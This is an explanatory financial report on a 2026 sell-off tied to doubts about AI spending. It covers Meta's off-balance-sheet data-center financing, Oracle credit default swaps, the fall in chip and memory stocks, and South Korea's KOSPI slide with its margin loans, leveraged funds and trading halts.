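Lenders did demand a higher premium on hyperscalers' bonds in mid-October, when spreads widened, though they have little reason to fear that Amazon won't repay. They may have been worried about the supply of new bonds, since the price of existing bonds tends to fall when a company keeps selling more. Shareholders worried instead that the data centers would earn less than they cost, because that loss would fall on them long before it reached the bondholders.

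### How a venture keeps debt off the balance sheet

Hyperion, the data center Meta is building in Louisiana, is a good example of off-balance-sheet borrowing because Meta published the main terms in October 2025.

Meta set up a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The two sides agreed to split the cost of buildings, power equipment and cooling, about $27 billion, in the same proportions, and Blue Owl's side raised part of its share by selling bonds privately. Meta manages the construction and will rent the finished campus. The bonds are the venture's debt, so they don't appear among Meta's own borrowings.

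Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. The short term lets Meta leave if it needs less computing power, and keeps the liability it must record at the start of the lease small. But bond investors would not normally finance a huge, specialized campus for decades on a four-year lease, so Meta gave the venture a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that period and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

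Suppose the agreed amount is $20 billion when Meta leaves and the campus is worth $12 billion. Meta would owe the $8 billion difference, if the cap allowed it. The venture could use that money to repay its lenders, who would be relying on Meta's credit much as its bondholders do. Meta would most likely leave when it had too much computing power, and other companies might then have too much as well. So Meta would owe the most under conditions that would also hurt the rest of its AI business.

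All of this is public, and Meta can afford an $8 billion payment. The venture also gives Meta flexibility and leaves some of the risk with other investors. But comparing hyperscalers by reported debt alone favors those that rent, because it leaves out lease commitments, and Oracle's are very large.

### CDS as insurance against the whole AI boom

An investor can buy credit default swaps (CDS) on Oracle without believing that Oracle will default. DiMauro (2026) reports in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that more investors were using these contracts to protect themselves against trouble at indebted AI companies.

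A fund that has lent $100 million to several private data-center projects may want insurance, but nobody sells CDS on those projects, and the fund can't easily sell the loans. It can instead buy five-year protection on $100 million of Oracle's debt. At 262 basis points, the price before the jump on October 14, the fund pays $2.62 million a year. When the price rises to 288, new buyers pay $260,000 a year more than the fund for the same protection. Over the remaining life of the contract, that advantage is worth about $1 million, which the fund can collect by selling the contract. If confidence in AI collapsed and the price reached 500, the gain would be nearly $9 million, even if Oracle never missed a payment.

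Investors can use Oracle's credit default swaps (CDS) to hedge against losses on AI because they trade more often than most and Oracle's fortunes depend heavily on AI. A bank that has lent to the owner of a building leased to Oracle has a more direct reason to buy them, since its borrower needs Oracle's rent to repay the loan. Both kinds of hedging can raise the price of the CDS without any bad news about Oracle.

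Trading volumes fit this explanation. Huxiu reports that average weekly trading in CDS on Oracle, Nvidia and other AI companies rose from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. Most of the increase in trading therefore came before CoreWeave's bonds fell.

The simultaneous rise in CDS prices in October is further evidence, because the cost of insuring Amazon's and Nvidia's debt reached records even though nothing that week suggested that either company had become less able to repay. The records are also less significant than they seem, because traders began quoting CDS regularly on some of the big technology companies, including Meta, only in late 2025.

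The price of default protection on Oracle's debt may exaggerate the risk. A price of 288 basis points implies a 21% chance of default within five years, but fewer than 2% of companies rated BBB have defaulted in that time. Hedging can't explain the whole gap, because sellers of protection always charge more than the average loss and Oracle has far larger lease commitments than a typical BBB company. Some buyers were probably also preparing for a downgrade to junk, which would push the price up.

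CDS prices are still useful for ranking borrowers. Sellers asked for much more to insure Oracle's debt than Amazon's because Oracle has less cash to fall back on. High CDS prices can also add to a borrower's trouble, because bond buyers look at them when deciding what yield to demand. Heavy hedging can therefore make a company's next loan more expensive.

### Where the doubt stopped

The table compares the borrowers, with CoreWeave for reference. Free cash flow is for June–August at Oracle and July–September at the others. Capital spending plans are for calendar 2026, except Oracle's, which run to May 2027.

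| Company | Credit rating | Free cash flow, latest quarter | Planned capital spending | Five-year CDS, mid-October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Junk | −$7.5bn | $37–39bn | about 1,000 |
| SoftBank | Junk | not comparable | not comparable | 424 |
| Oracle | BBB (Fitch, late 2025) | −$5.4bn | $90–95bn | 288 |
| Amazon | High investment grade | −$35bn | $220bn | Record, far below Oracle |
| Alphabet | High investment grade | Negative | $195–205bn | Record, far below Oracle |
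| Meta | High investment grade | Negative | $135–145bn | Record, far below Oracle |
| Microsoft | High investment grade | Positive | $170bn | No figure reported |

Amazon had the largest cash shortfall and one of the lowest CDS prices. Lenders evidently cared less about how much a company was spending than about its other sources of repayment if AI disappointed. CoreWeave has almost none, and SoftBank has investments that would lose value at the same time. Oracle's software profits are large compared with its interest payments but not with its future rents. The other four have some of the most profitable businesses in the world.

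Investors had serious doubts about repayment by companies riskier than Oracle, which was itself near the borderline. They asked safer companies for a little more yield and sold some shares in them, but those companies kept building. The evidence is weaker for Oracle than for the four larger spenders, because Oracle had already raised its money and did not have to sell new bonds in October. It expects to spend up to $95 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027, and its promise to issue no more debt covers only calendar 2026. Its next large bond sale will show what lenders charge it more clearly than the price of its CDS, which hedging distorts.

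## Why did chip stocks fall while chip sales were growing?

Chip makers had much less debt than Oracle or SoftBank. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had just reported 41% revenue growth, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026). Yet the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) fell 15.7%, from 13,217.82 on October 6 to 11,137.29 on October 16, while the S&P 500 lost about 2%.

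### How far chip and server stocks fell

Most reports counted eight straight losing sessions to October 16, which the index data confirm, but Kiplinger counted nine. According to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026), Nasdaq data show that the index closed lower on every trading day from October 7 to October 16, then rose on Monday, October 19. Kiplinger may have included October 6, the day before the first loss.

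SOXX, an exchange-traded fund that tracks a similar index of chip stocks, fell about 16%, from $589.45 to $493.39. *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the fund was still up 64% for the year. *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%* (Holloway, 2026) gives a smaller loss because it measures the change over 20 days, which includes gains in the weeks before the streak. On October 6, when the S&P 500 set its record, SOXX was already about 10% below its high for the past year.

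The widely quoted Reuters figure of more than $1.6 trillion in lost market value covers the six sessions from October 7 to October 14. *US chip stocks face $2 trillion loss* (Mullick, 2026) gives the figure as $1.64 trillion. The total was heading for $2 trillion on October 15, when the SOX was down 3.3%, but stocks recovered later that day. A further fall of 3.83% on Friday probably took the total to about $2 trillion.

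Ehsan lists how much individual chip companies lost that Friday.

| Company | Main products | Change on October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Processors and AI chips | −5.95% |
| Intel | Processors | −5.79% |
| Micron | Memory | −5.63% |
| KLA | Chip-making equipment | −5.00% |
| Lam Research | Chip-making equipment | −4.87% |
| Applied Materials | Chip-making equipment | −4.82% |
| Broadcom | Custom AI and networking chips | −4.52% |
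| Nvidia | AI chips | −1.43% |

Server makers had their worst day on Wednesday, October 14, when Dell lost about 11%. 杨 reports that investors worried that businesses were spending too little on AI to support the build-out. Barclays downgraded Dell that morning for a narrower reason. *Dell Falls 8% as Barclays Cuts Rating and Target to $574* (Moadel, 2026) reports that analyst Tim Long still expected Dell to beat earnings forecasts, but by less than before. The shares were down 8% at $526.86 when Moadel wrote, so they had closed at about $573 on Tuesday. Long's new target of $574 was almost the same as that close, which meant that Dell was fully priced before it fell.

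### From the lender to the chip maker

A chip maker with no debt can lose sales when its customers can't borrow as much. A neocloud with $2 billion of its own money can order $10 billion of chips if a lender will finance 80% of the cost. If the lender gets nervous and will finance only 60%, the neocloud can order only $5 billion. It cancels or postpones half of its order, even though its customers want as much computing power as before.

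Suppose the order had gone to a chip designer with sales of $50 billion a year. The designer spends $15 billion on manufacturing, which varies with the number of chips, and $15 billion on research, staff and offices, which it has to pay for however many chips it sells. That leaves a profit of $20 billion. Losing $5 billion of orders cuts its sales by 10% but saves only $1.5 billion in manufacturing costs, so profit falls by 17.5%, to $16.5 billion.

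Server makers have thinner margins. One with the same $50 billion of sales might spend $45 billion on components and $3 billion on fixed costs, and keep $2 billion. A 10% drop in orders would cut its profit by a quarter.

Equipment makers can lose sales while chip sales are still growing. A chip manufacturer with 100 machines might replace 10 of them each year and buy another 20 to expand its output by 20%. If it decides that 10% growth is enough, its yearly order falls from 30 machines to 20. Ehsan considers equipment makers the most exposed companies in the chain because chip manufacturers can quickly delay building factories.

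Canceled neocloud orders probably explain only a small part of chip stocks' October losses. Chip stocks had fallen for four sessions before investors started dumping CoreWeave's bonds. CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2026 was only about 5% of the four largest spenders' total. Other buyers would probably have taken any chips CoreWeave gave up, since Microsoft had cut its spending forecast only because suppliers were late.

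Nvidia's share price is further evidence against the explanation that investors feared canceled neocloud orders. Nvidia is the neoclouds' main supplier and has invested in CoreWeave, so that fear should have hurt its shares more than most. But they fell 6.6% in the week of October 12–16, while the SOX fell more than 11%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026).

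Investors had more reason to fear that the hyperscalers would slow their spending. According to Ehsan, Sebastian Raedler of Bank of America noted that forecasts of their capital spending had roughly tripled since early 2025, to $1 trillion. He warned that past investment booms of this size had mostly disappointed investors, even when the technology did well. If hyperscalers merely stopped increasing their spending, chip makers that had planned for growth would have too much capacity.

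### Why memory makers swing most

The two main types of memory chip are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. One maker's standard DRAM does much the same job as another's, so buyers choose mainly on price. Nvidia has more control over its prices because many customers have written software for its chips and can't easily switch.

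A memory-chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so when demand jumps, makers can't produce much more for a while, and prices soar. They all respond by building factories, which tend to open around the same time. Prices then drop, but each company keeps its factories running because it has already spent most of the money. Customers make the swings larger by stockpiling chips when they expect prices to rise and using up their inventory when they expect prices to fall.

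The table extends the earlier example to a memory maker with the same $50 billion of sales but higher fixed costs. Both companies lose 10% of their orders. In the last column the memory maker also has to cut its prices by 20%.

| $ billion | Chip designer | Memory maker, same prices | Memory maker, prices down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Sales after | 45 | 45 | 36 |
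| Costs that vary with output | 13.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Fixed costs | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Profit after | 16.5 | 11 | 2 |
| Change in profit | −17.5% | −27% | −87% |

The lower price causes most of the drop in profit because it reduces the revenue from each chip without reducing costs. Something similar happened to Micron in its 2023 fiscal year, when its revenue halved and it went from a profit of $8.7 billion to a loss of $5.8 billion.

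Higher prices have the opposite effect, so memory shares also rise faster than others. *Storage Shares Rise as Chip Index Ends Eight-Session Slide* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on the afternoon of October 19, the SOX was up 2.8%, Micron 4.2%, and Sandisk, which makes flash memory, 7.2%. Memory makers had fallen further than the index the week before.

### The forecasts for 2028

In November two banks warned of a memory downturn in 2028. *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh* (Park, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected demand for DRAM to exceed supply by 5.1% in 2027 but by only 1.2% in 2028. Goldman expected the gap to narrow because the Chinese maker CXMT was increasing production and demand for PCs and smartphones was likely to soften. It forecast that prices of both conventional DRAM and NAND flash would fall by around 20% in 2028. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley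 warned of a "2028 profit cliff".

Both banks cut their price targets for the two big Korean memory makers, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics.

| Bank and date | Company | Old target (won) | New target (won) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, November 9 | SK hynix | 2,600,000 | 1,600,000 | 38% |
| Morgan Stanley, November 9 | Samsung | 381,000 | 309,000 | 19% |
| Goldman Sachs, November 22 | SK hynix | 3,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 43% |
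| Goldman Sachs, November 22 | Samsung | 500,000 | 350,000 | 30% |

Goldman expected prices to fall even though it still expected a slight shortage in 2028. Prices had risen because buyers were competing for every available chip, and they compete less as the shortage eases. If a chip costs $4 to make and sells for $10, a 20% price cut removes a third of the profit, though makers could earn some of that back by selling more chips.

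A downturn two years away can greatly reduce a share's value today. An investor who wants to earn 8% a year would pay $125 for a share that earns $10 a year forever. If profits will halve permanently after two years, the share is worth only about $71, or seven times its current profit. This is why memory shares can look cheap near the top of a cycle. In June, Bank of America argued that Micron was undervalued at less than ten times its earnings. Investors who expected those earnings to last would have agreed, but those who expected them to fall may have thought the price was about right.

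The new forecasts appeared weeks after the October sell-off, so they can't have caused it. But investors could already have had the same worry, since chip makers' plans for new factories were public. By November 25 the Korean shares had fallen so far that even Goldman's reduced targets were about twice the market price.

### Weaker demand, or a lower price for the same profits?

A share price equals yearly profit per share multiplied by the price-earnings ratio, which is how much investors pay for each dollar of profit. If analysts expect a company to earn $10 a share and its share price falls from $300 to $253, about as large a drop as the SOX's, the ratio falls from 30 to 25.3. If analysts also cut their profit forecast to $9.50, the ratio falls only to 26.6, and the lower forecast explains the rest of the price drop.

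That ratio had plenty of room to fall. By October 6 the SOX had gained 87% since the end of 2025, when it stood at 7,083.13, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). Revenue growth like TSMC's wouldn't justify such a gain on its own, but profits can grow much faster than sales, particularly at memory makers.

Dell's shares had also become expensive quickly. They closed at $434.06 on June 24 (Moadel, 2026, *Dell Drops 6%, Western Digital Rises 5%*) and rose by almost a third before Barclays' downgrade.

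Owning chip stocks had been fund managers' most crowded trade since at least July, and the stocks had already dropped suddenly twice that summer. In early June they lost $1.3 trillion in a single day, and Micron fell 13% (Reuters, *Chip slump erases $1.3tr in stock value*, 2026). In late July the world's 20 leading chip companies lost more than $1.5 trillion in three days. SK hynix fell 9.6% after reporting record revenue and profit, because analysts had expected even more (樊, *抛售愈演愈烈！全球芯片龙头股三天蒸发超1.5万亿美元*, 2026). Michael Field, chief equity strategist at Morningstar, blamed a collapse in confidence but still liked most AI chip stocks. He pointed out that their valuations depend on cash flows far in the future.

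Demand for AI hardware showed little sign of falling in October. Amazon and Alphabet kept their spending forecasts for the year. Oracle had recently rented out old chips at higher prices than before. A few days after the losing streak ended, EconoTimes reported that the server maker Super Micro had raised its estimate of quarterly revenue to as much as $19.5 billion.

Chip stocks then fell again without any cut in orders from the biggest buyers. On October 22 the SOX lost 6.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). That week Meta raised the low end of its capital spending forecast by $5 billion and the ten-year Treasury yield fell to 4.96%, so neither weaker orders from Meta nor higher interest rates can explain the drop. Investors had apparently stopped treating more AI spending as good news, perhaps because they doubted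 the buyers could keep it up.

Demand was clearly weaker outside AI. Intel's shares were down 25% before the market opened on October 30, after the company gave a poor forecast. *Intel Plunges 25% as Weak Outlook and PC Slump Overshadow Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) attributes this to a slump in PCs and a memory shortage. AI may have contributed to both, since data centers compete with PC makers for memory and push up its price. AMD and Dell, which also depend partly on PCs, were down 10% and 13% that morning, but Nvidia was down only 3%.

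Long's doubts about Dell were also about demand, as he saw no sign yet of a real jump in ordinary companies' spending on AI. These companies buy far less AI hardware than hyperscalers do, but they are among the customers who must eventually pay for AI services for the build-out to earn a return.

Most of October's fall in AI chip stocks therefore seems to have come from investors paying less for roughly the same expected profits. The later fall in Dell's stock is harder to explain by the company's results. *Dell Stock Plunges 10% in the AI Selloff* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the stock fell 10% on November 20 without any company news, bringing its loss for the month to 34%. The November forecasts suggest that investors also had good reason to expect lower profits from memory makers in 2028.

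Chip sales in October could have grown even if AI demand was falling, because they reflected orders that customers had placed months earlier. If a neocloud lost its financing that month and canceled an order for 2027, the chip maker's revenue wouldn't be affected until 2027.

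## Why did South Korea's market fall so much further than others?

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, Korea's two big memory makers, account for nearly half the value of the KOSPI, so doubts about AI spending hit the whole Korean market. In the week of October 12–16, the index fell 14.46%, its largest weekly drop since October 2008 (金融界, *韩股本周累跌14.46%，创2008年10月以来最大周跌幅*, 2026), while the S&P 500 fell 1.9%.

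The two companies account for only part of that gap. Foreign investors had been selling Korean shares all year, and by October the pension funds, companies and individuals who used to buy from them had little room or money left to buy more. Falling prices then forced leveraged funds and some investors who had bought with borrowed money to sell.

### October's fall and the year's decline

The KOSPI had its worst day of the week on Thursday, October 15, falling 7.57% to 5,554.22. Lee's *Black Thursday* reports that Samsung lost 9.48% that day and SK hynix 11.06%. The index rose 2.05% on Friday to end the week at 5,668.05. The weekly figure implies that the KOSPI started the week at about 6,626, so it had lost 16.2% by Thursday's close, slightly more than the 15.5% in EconoTimes' headline.

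Korean shares started falling before American ones. The KOSPI fell for seven sessions in a row beginning on October 6, and trading in Seoul that day ended hours before the S&P 500 set its record in New York. US chip stocks began their losing streak later that day or on October 7, depending on the measure. The news about CoreWeave and US inflation deepened Thursday's losses, but it can't have started the Korean decline. By Thursday's close, investors had lost 20.7%, or more than 1,100 trillion won (about $820 billion).

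Japan and Taiwan also have large chip industries, but their markets fell less. Their October figures come from EconoTimes' *KOSPI Ends Oct. 15 at 5,554.22 After Intraday Trading Halt* (2026). For comparison, the table includes a bad day in July, covered in Lee's *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off* (2026).

| Market | July 29 | October 15 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea (KOSPI) | −5.98% | −7.57% |
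| Japan (Nikkei 225) | −2.81% | −4.9% |
| Taiwan (TAIEX) | −4.65% | −3.41% |

October 15 was far from the KOSPI's worst day of 2026. The index fell 8.29% on June 8 (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*), 9.99% on June 23 (Jun, 2026, *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*) and 10.84% on July 28 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Seoul shares open higher on bargain hunting after chip rout*). It also rose sharply at times, gaining 28.45% in May and more than 8% on June 9.

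The next table measures the decline from the record close of June 22.

| Date | KOSPI close | Change on the day | Below the record close |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | 9,114.55 | +0.7% | – |
| June 23 | 8,203.84 | −9.99% | 10.0% |
| July 28 | 6,023.66 | −10.84% | 33.9% |
| July 30 | 5,593.56 | −1.23% | 38.6% |
| October 15 | 5,554.22 | −7.57% | 39.1% |
| November 25 | 4,697.51 | −6.16% | 48.5% |
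| December 4 | 5,241.55 | −5.01% | 42.5% |

The index recovered to just above 7,000 by early October, and the seven-session fall then took it back to its end-of-July level. Most of the decline up to mid-October therefore happened in June and July.

On October 15, Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, gave a different figure, saying the KOSPI was down 40.4% from a peak of 9,385 on June 19. A fall from 9,385 to 5,554 is 40.8%. A 40.4% fall would put the index at about 5,594, so he may have calculated it before the market closed, or used the July 30 close of 5,593.56, which 서울신문's *코스피, 1.23% 내린 5593.56 마감* (2026) reported. The 9,385 peak was an intraday high. *KOSPI slips from record high amid US-Iran uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) reports that the index closed at 9,052.42 that day. The fall from the record close to October 15 was 39.1%.

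Daishin compared the decline with seven earlier Korean market crises, including those of 1987, 1997, 2000 and 2008, in which the median fall was 43.7%. On October 15 the KOSPI had still fallen less than that by any measure, but by November 20 it was 46.6% below its record close. The median is a poor guide to how much further the market could drop, because three of the seven falls were deeper. The comparison also doesn't account for causes. In 1997 Korea ran short of foreign currency and many companies collapsed, whereas in 2026 its biggest companies were reporting record profits.

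### Two companies in every index fund

Samsung and SK hynix had also led the market up. *Chip giants push KOSPI past 9,000, masking broader market weakness* (Lee, 2026) reports that when the index first closed above 9,000 on June 18, most of the gain came from chip and other large technology shares, while the broader market was weak. Anyone who bought a KOSPI index fund was putting almost half of their money into these two memory makers, whose profits swing more than those of most chip companies.

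By a rough estimate, the two companies' shares account for the whole difference between the Korean and Japanese markets' falls on October 15. If the two companies made up half the KOSPI and fell by about 10.3% on average, they took 5.1 percentage points off the index. The other half of the market must then have lost about 4.9%, the same as the Nikkei.

But some evidence suggests the problem went beyond Samsung and SK hynix. The Kosdaq, Korea's index of mostly smaller companies, contains neither, and it fell 7.65%. It does include many chip suppliers, but so does the rest of the KOSPI. A single chip maker, TSMC, dominates Taiwan's index, yet that index lost only 3.41%, which is also hard to explain by concentration alone. TSMC makes chips to order and has steadier prices than memory makers, so concentration probably does the most damage when the dominant companies are in a volatile business.

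Korea's large AI hardware industry also gave foreign investors a reason to use its market to bet on AI. An American fund manager who becomes nervous about data centers can sell Korean shares in minutes, including shares in companies that have little to do with AI. Hyundai Motor lost 5.74% on October 15.

### Foreign sellers and missing buyers

Foreign investors sold a net 3.6 trillion won (about $2.7 billion) of KOSPI shares that Thursday, their eighth straight day of net selling. The market lost nearly 400 trillion won of value, more than 100 times the amount they sold. Every sale needs a buyer, so sellers must lower their price until someone is willing to buy. If few investors are ready to buy, modest sales can lower the value of every share in the market.

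By October, foreigners had sold a net 200 trillion won of Korean shares during the year, including in months when the market soared. David Chung, who runs the investment firm Redpoint Partners, argued that month that with so much selling, the important question was "who is willing and able to absorb it". Lee (2026), in *KOSPI's biggest October rout problem*, goes through the usual buyers and finds most of them short of money or room to buy more.

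South Korea's largest pension fund, run by the National Pension Service, had little room to buy shares in October. Such funds normally keep Korean shares within a set percentage range of their portfolio, so they sell after a rise and buy after a fall. But the pension service raised its permitted range during the rally and didn't sell enough near the peak. On October 12, pension funds and similar institutions bought a net 145 billion won of shares while foreigners sold 2.02 trillion. The next day the pension funds bought 51.4 billion won, about 1% of the 4.54 trillion that foreigners sold.

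Companies were also finishing their share buybacks, which support the price because the company keeps buying regardless of the news. Samsung completed a 15-trillion-won program on October 6, the day the KOSPI's losing streak began. SK hynix had spent 37 trillion of a planned 40 trillion won by October 14, and the remaining 3 trillion was less than foreigners sold on Thursday alone.

Individual investors had less money to spend. On June 23 they bought a record 11.11 trillion won of shares, nearly twice what foreigners sold, but on October 15 they bought only 1.29 trillion. Institutions, including brokers, fund managers and pension funds, bought another 1.69 trillion that day.

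Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them hoping to buy them back for less, also added to demand in the summer. In July, investors had sold short 27.7% of the shares in the iShares MSCI South Korea ETF, a US-listed fund that tracks Korean companies. They closed 43% of those bets within two weeks by buying shares back, which helped the August recovery. By mid-October, only 8.7% of the fund's shares were sold short, so short sellers would need to buy back far fewer shares if prices started to rise.

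By then, Korean shares were priced at 5.1 times the next year's expected profits, according to Goldman Sachs. That looked cheap, but memory shares often do when profits are near a peak. Morgan Stanley's ratio of share prices to the companies' net assets was 1.05, close to its historical average.

Past recoveries gave buyers less reason than usual to expect a rebound. In the crises of 2008, 2011 and 2020, the KOSPI rebounded within three months 84% of the time after the VKOSPI, Korea's equivalent of the VIX, rose above 45. But Chung pointed out that 45 had become a normal reading in 2026. The VKOSPI stood at 56 on October 15, after a peak of 97 in June. At 56, traders expected the KOSPI to move by less than about 3.5% on two days in three. The equivalent figure for the S&P 500 was 1.4% when the VIX was at 22.

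### Margin loans and forced sales

Many Korean individuals buy shares with money borrowed from their brokers. Outstanding margin loans reached a record 38 trillion won on May 29 (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level*). Loans used to buy Samsung and SK hynix shares came to 8.4 trillion won in early June, or 22% of the total, which is well below the two companies' weight in the KOSPI.

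The shortest form of credit lasts until the trade settles. The customer puts up 30–40% of the price and owes the rest two trading days later. If the customer doesn't pay, the broker sells the shares in the next morning's opening auction at whatever price it can get. Ordinary margin loans last longer, but the broker can sell the shares if their value falls too far relative to the loan.

Suppose an investor buys 10 million won of shares with 4 million won of savings and a 6-million-won loan. The broker requires the shares to be worth at least 140% of the loan, or 8.4 million won, so a 16% fall takes them to the limit. After a 20% fall they are worth 8 million won, and the investor must add cash or let the broker sell. Selling at that price repays the loan and leaves 2 million won, half of the savings. The sale also pushes the share price down, which may take other borrowers to the limit.

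Noh Dong-gil of Shinhan Securities estimated that investors often start selling voluntarily when losses approach 15% and that the risk of forced sales rises sharply at around 20%. The KOSPI fell 20.7% in seven sessions, so an investor who had borrowed to buy the index at the start of that period would have reached the 20% level.

Judging by the published figures, forced sales alone appear to have been small. On June 5, when the KOSPI fell 5.54%, brokers sold 166.2 billion won of shares over unpaid balances, up from 16.8–33.1 billion won on each of the four previous days. Jun describes this as 9.1% of margin loans, but that must be a percentage of the shortest-term credit, about 1.8 trillion won, because 166.2 billion won is only 0.4% of the 38 trillion won in margin loans. Forced sales of that size would have equaled less than 5% of what foreigners sold on October 15. They can still move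 prices at the opening, because brokers place them at the same time and don't wait for better offers. The figure also excludes shares that borrowers sold before their brokers forced them to.

Margin selling explains the July fall better than the October one. On July 29, individuals sold a net 2.93 trillion won of KOSPI shares, almost four times as much as foreigners did. On October 15, individuals were net buyers, so any forced sales were smaller than other individuals' purchases.

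### Funds that have to sell after a fall

A leveraged exchange-traded fund is designed to multiply an index's daily return, usually by two or three. To maintain that multiple, it must adjust its holdings every day, selling when the index falls.

Take a fund with 1,000 billion won of investors' money that doubles the KOSPI's daily return. It needs 2,000 billion won of exposure to the index, which it gets through shares, futures or contracts with banks. This is what happens after a fall of 7.57%:

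| Billion won | Before | After the fall | Needed for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' money | 1,000 | 848.6 | 848.6 |
| Exposure to the index | 2,000 | 1,848.6 | 1,697.2 |

The fund has lost 151.4 billion won, twice 7.57% of its assets. Its exposure is now more than double the money it has left, so it must sell 151.4 billion won of exposure, about 15% of its assets at the start of the day.

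The general rule for a fund that multiplies daily returns by L, when the index falls by r, is:

Sales as a share of starting assets = L × (L − 1) × r

For L = 2 this gives 2r, or 15.1%. A fund that triples returns (L = 3) must sell 6r, or 45.4%. A fund that bets against the index (L = −1) also has to sell 2r after a fall, to make its bet bigger. After a rise, all of these funds have to buy, so they make large moves larger in both directions.

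Some Korean funds double the return of a single company's shares. On October 15, such a fund tracking SK hynix would have had to sell exposure equal to 22% of its assets. In July, analysts blamed these funds and the market's dependence on chips for a cycle in which falling prices led to more selling.

Double-return funds would have needed about 24 trillion won of assets to sell as much on October 15 as foreigners did. New money reduces the amount these funds have to sell when the market falls. If investors add cash equal to 7.57% of a fund's starting assets on the day of the fall, the purchases the fund has to make with the new money cancel out its sales. Investors were putting money into leveraged products in October, including the KODEX Leverage ETF and an American fund that triples Korean returns. That reduced the selling at first but made the funds larger, so they would have to sell more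 if the market fell again.

Selling on October 15 sped up in the afternoon, which is equally consistent with funds adjusting before the close and with ordinary investors giving up hope.

### Did the trading halts help?

One of the Korea Exchange's two kinds of halt, the sidecar, suspends program trading for five minutes. In program trading, computers place large batches of orders. The exchange starts a sell-side sidecar when the most traded futures contract on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large companies, stays at least 5% below the previous close for a minute. A buy-side sidecar suspends programmed purchases after an equally sharp rise.

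A circuit breaker stops all trading. The first stage begins when the KOSPI stays at least 8% below the previous close for a minute, the second at 15% and the third at 20%. The first two stop trading for 20 minutes each, and the third closes the market for the day. On October 15, the sell-side sidecar took effect at 9:07 a.m. and the first-stage circuit breaker at 12:38 p.m.

The exchange had used circuit breakers on the KOSPI only six times before 2026, but used them at least seven times in 2026, including twice in March after the Iran war began. On the five days it used them from June onward, the index was down about 8% when trading stopped. It fell further after trading resumed on June 23 and July 28, ending down 9.99% and 10.84%. It recovered some ground on July 29, ending down 5.98%, and changed little on June 8 and October 15, ending down 8.29% and 7.57%.

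Those results don't show that halts calm the market, although the falls might have been worse without them. A pause gives investors time to check the news and borrowers time to find cash. The prospect of a pause can also lead investors to sell before trading stops. Neither kind of halt gives pension funds more room to buy or makes foreigners want Korean shares.

Some sidecar counts include both buy-side and sell-side sidecars, while others include only sell-side ones. Lee counted the sell-side sidecar on October 15 as the year's 27th. On November 25, Park put the year's total at 62, compared with 26 in 2008. Lee's count must include only sell-side sidecars, because the exchange allows at most one sidecar a day and there were only 29 trading days from October 16 to November 25, too few for 35 more.

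The next sell-side sidecar came 11 trading days later, on October 30, according to *코스피 4%대 급락…11거래일만에 '매도 사이드카' 발동* (곽, 2026). Others followed on November 5, according to *코스피, 매도 사이드카 발동⋯4% 급락* (윤, 2026), and on November 23 and 25. Of the 62 sidecars by November 25, at least 31 were therefore sell-side and at most 31 were buy-side, so the total is better evidence of volatility than of a falling market.

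### What the authorities did

At an emergency meeting on the afternoon of October 15, financial authorities called the sell-off excessive, judging by its speed and by who was buying and selling, and said that Korea's main industries still had solid earnings. The forced and automatic selling supports their claim that the sell-off was excessive. But the KOSPI fell another 15.4% by November 25, so investors who took the authorities' view as a sign that prices had reached the bottom did badly.

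*KOSPI rout fuels calls for bolder stabilization measures* (Lee, 2026) reports that regulators temporarily eased the collateral rules for margin loans in early November. In the earlier example, lowering the requirement from 140% to 130% would mean the broker could sell only after a 22% fall, instead of a 16% one. The delay helps the borrower if prices recover soon. Otherwise the borrower pays more interest and may lose more. By November 25 the KOSPI was about a third below its early-October level, too large a fall for such a change to save many heavy borrowers.

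Jung Jeom-sik, floor leader of the opposition People Power Party, called on November 22 for emergency measures against a possible "Black Monday". Others wanted the government to use its market stabilization fund, a pool of money for buying shares in a crisis. Kim Jin-wook, chief economist at Citi Korea, told a meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung that even hinting at the fund could discourage short sellers. By the start of December, investors hoped the fund would be enlarged to 20 trillion won. Foreigners would sell that much in less than six days at their October 15 pace, so Kim is probably right that the threat of using the fund matters more than the money in it.

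The sharpest dispute was over short selling, which critics wanted to restrict. From November 2 to November 19, investors sold short 21.6 trillion won of shares on the KOSPI and Kosdaq, and foreigners accounted for 75.1% of that amount. Taiwan announced restrictions on November 21, barring short-sale orders below the previous day's close for any share that had fallen in the prior session.

The Korean government hesitated to restrict short selling because it wants MSCI, whose indexes guide many international funds, to classify Korea as a developed market. Limits on short selling have been one obstacle, and Korea banned the practice entirely from late 2023 until March 2025. Restrictions might also drive away foreign buyers when the market needed them most.

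Short selling could have sped up the falls in November, but its volume isn't evidence that it was the main cause. It averaged about 1.5 trillion won a day, about 6% of the 25.1 trillion won of shares traded on the KOSPI on December 4. Some of it hedged shares that investors already owned, and short sellers must eventually buy back what they sold.

### From October to December 4

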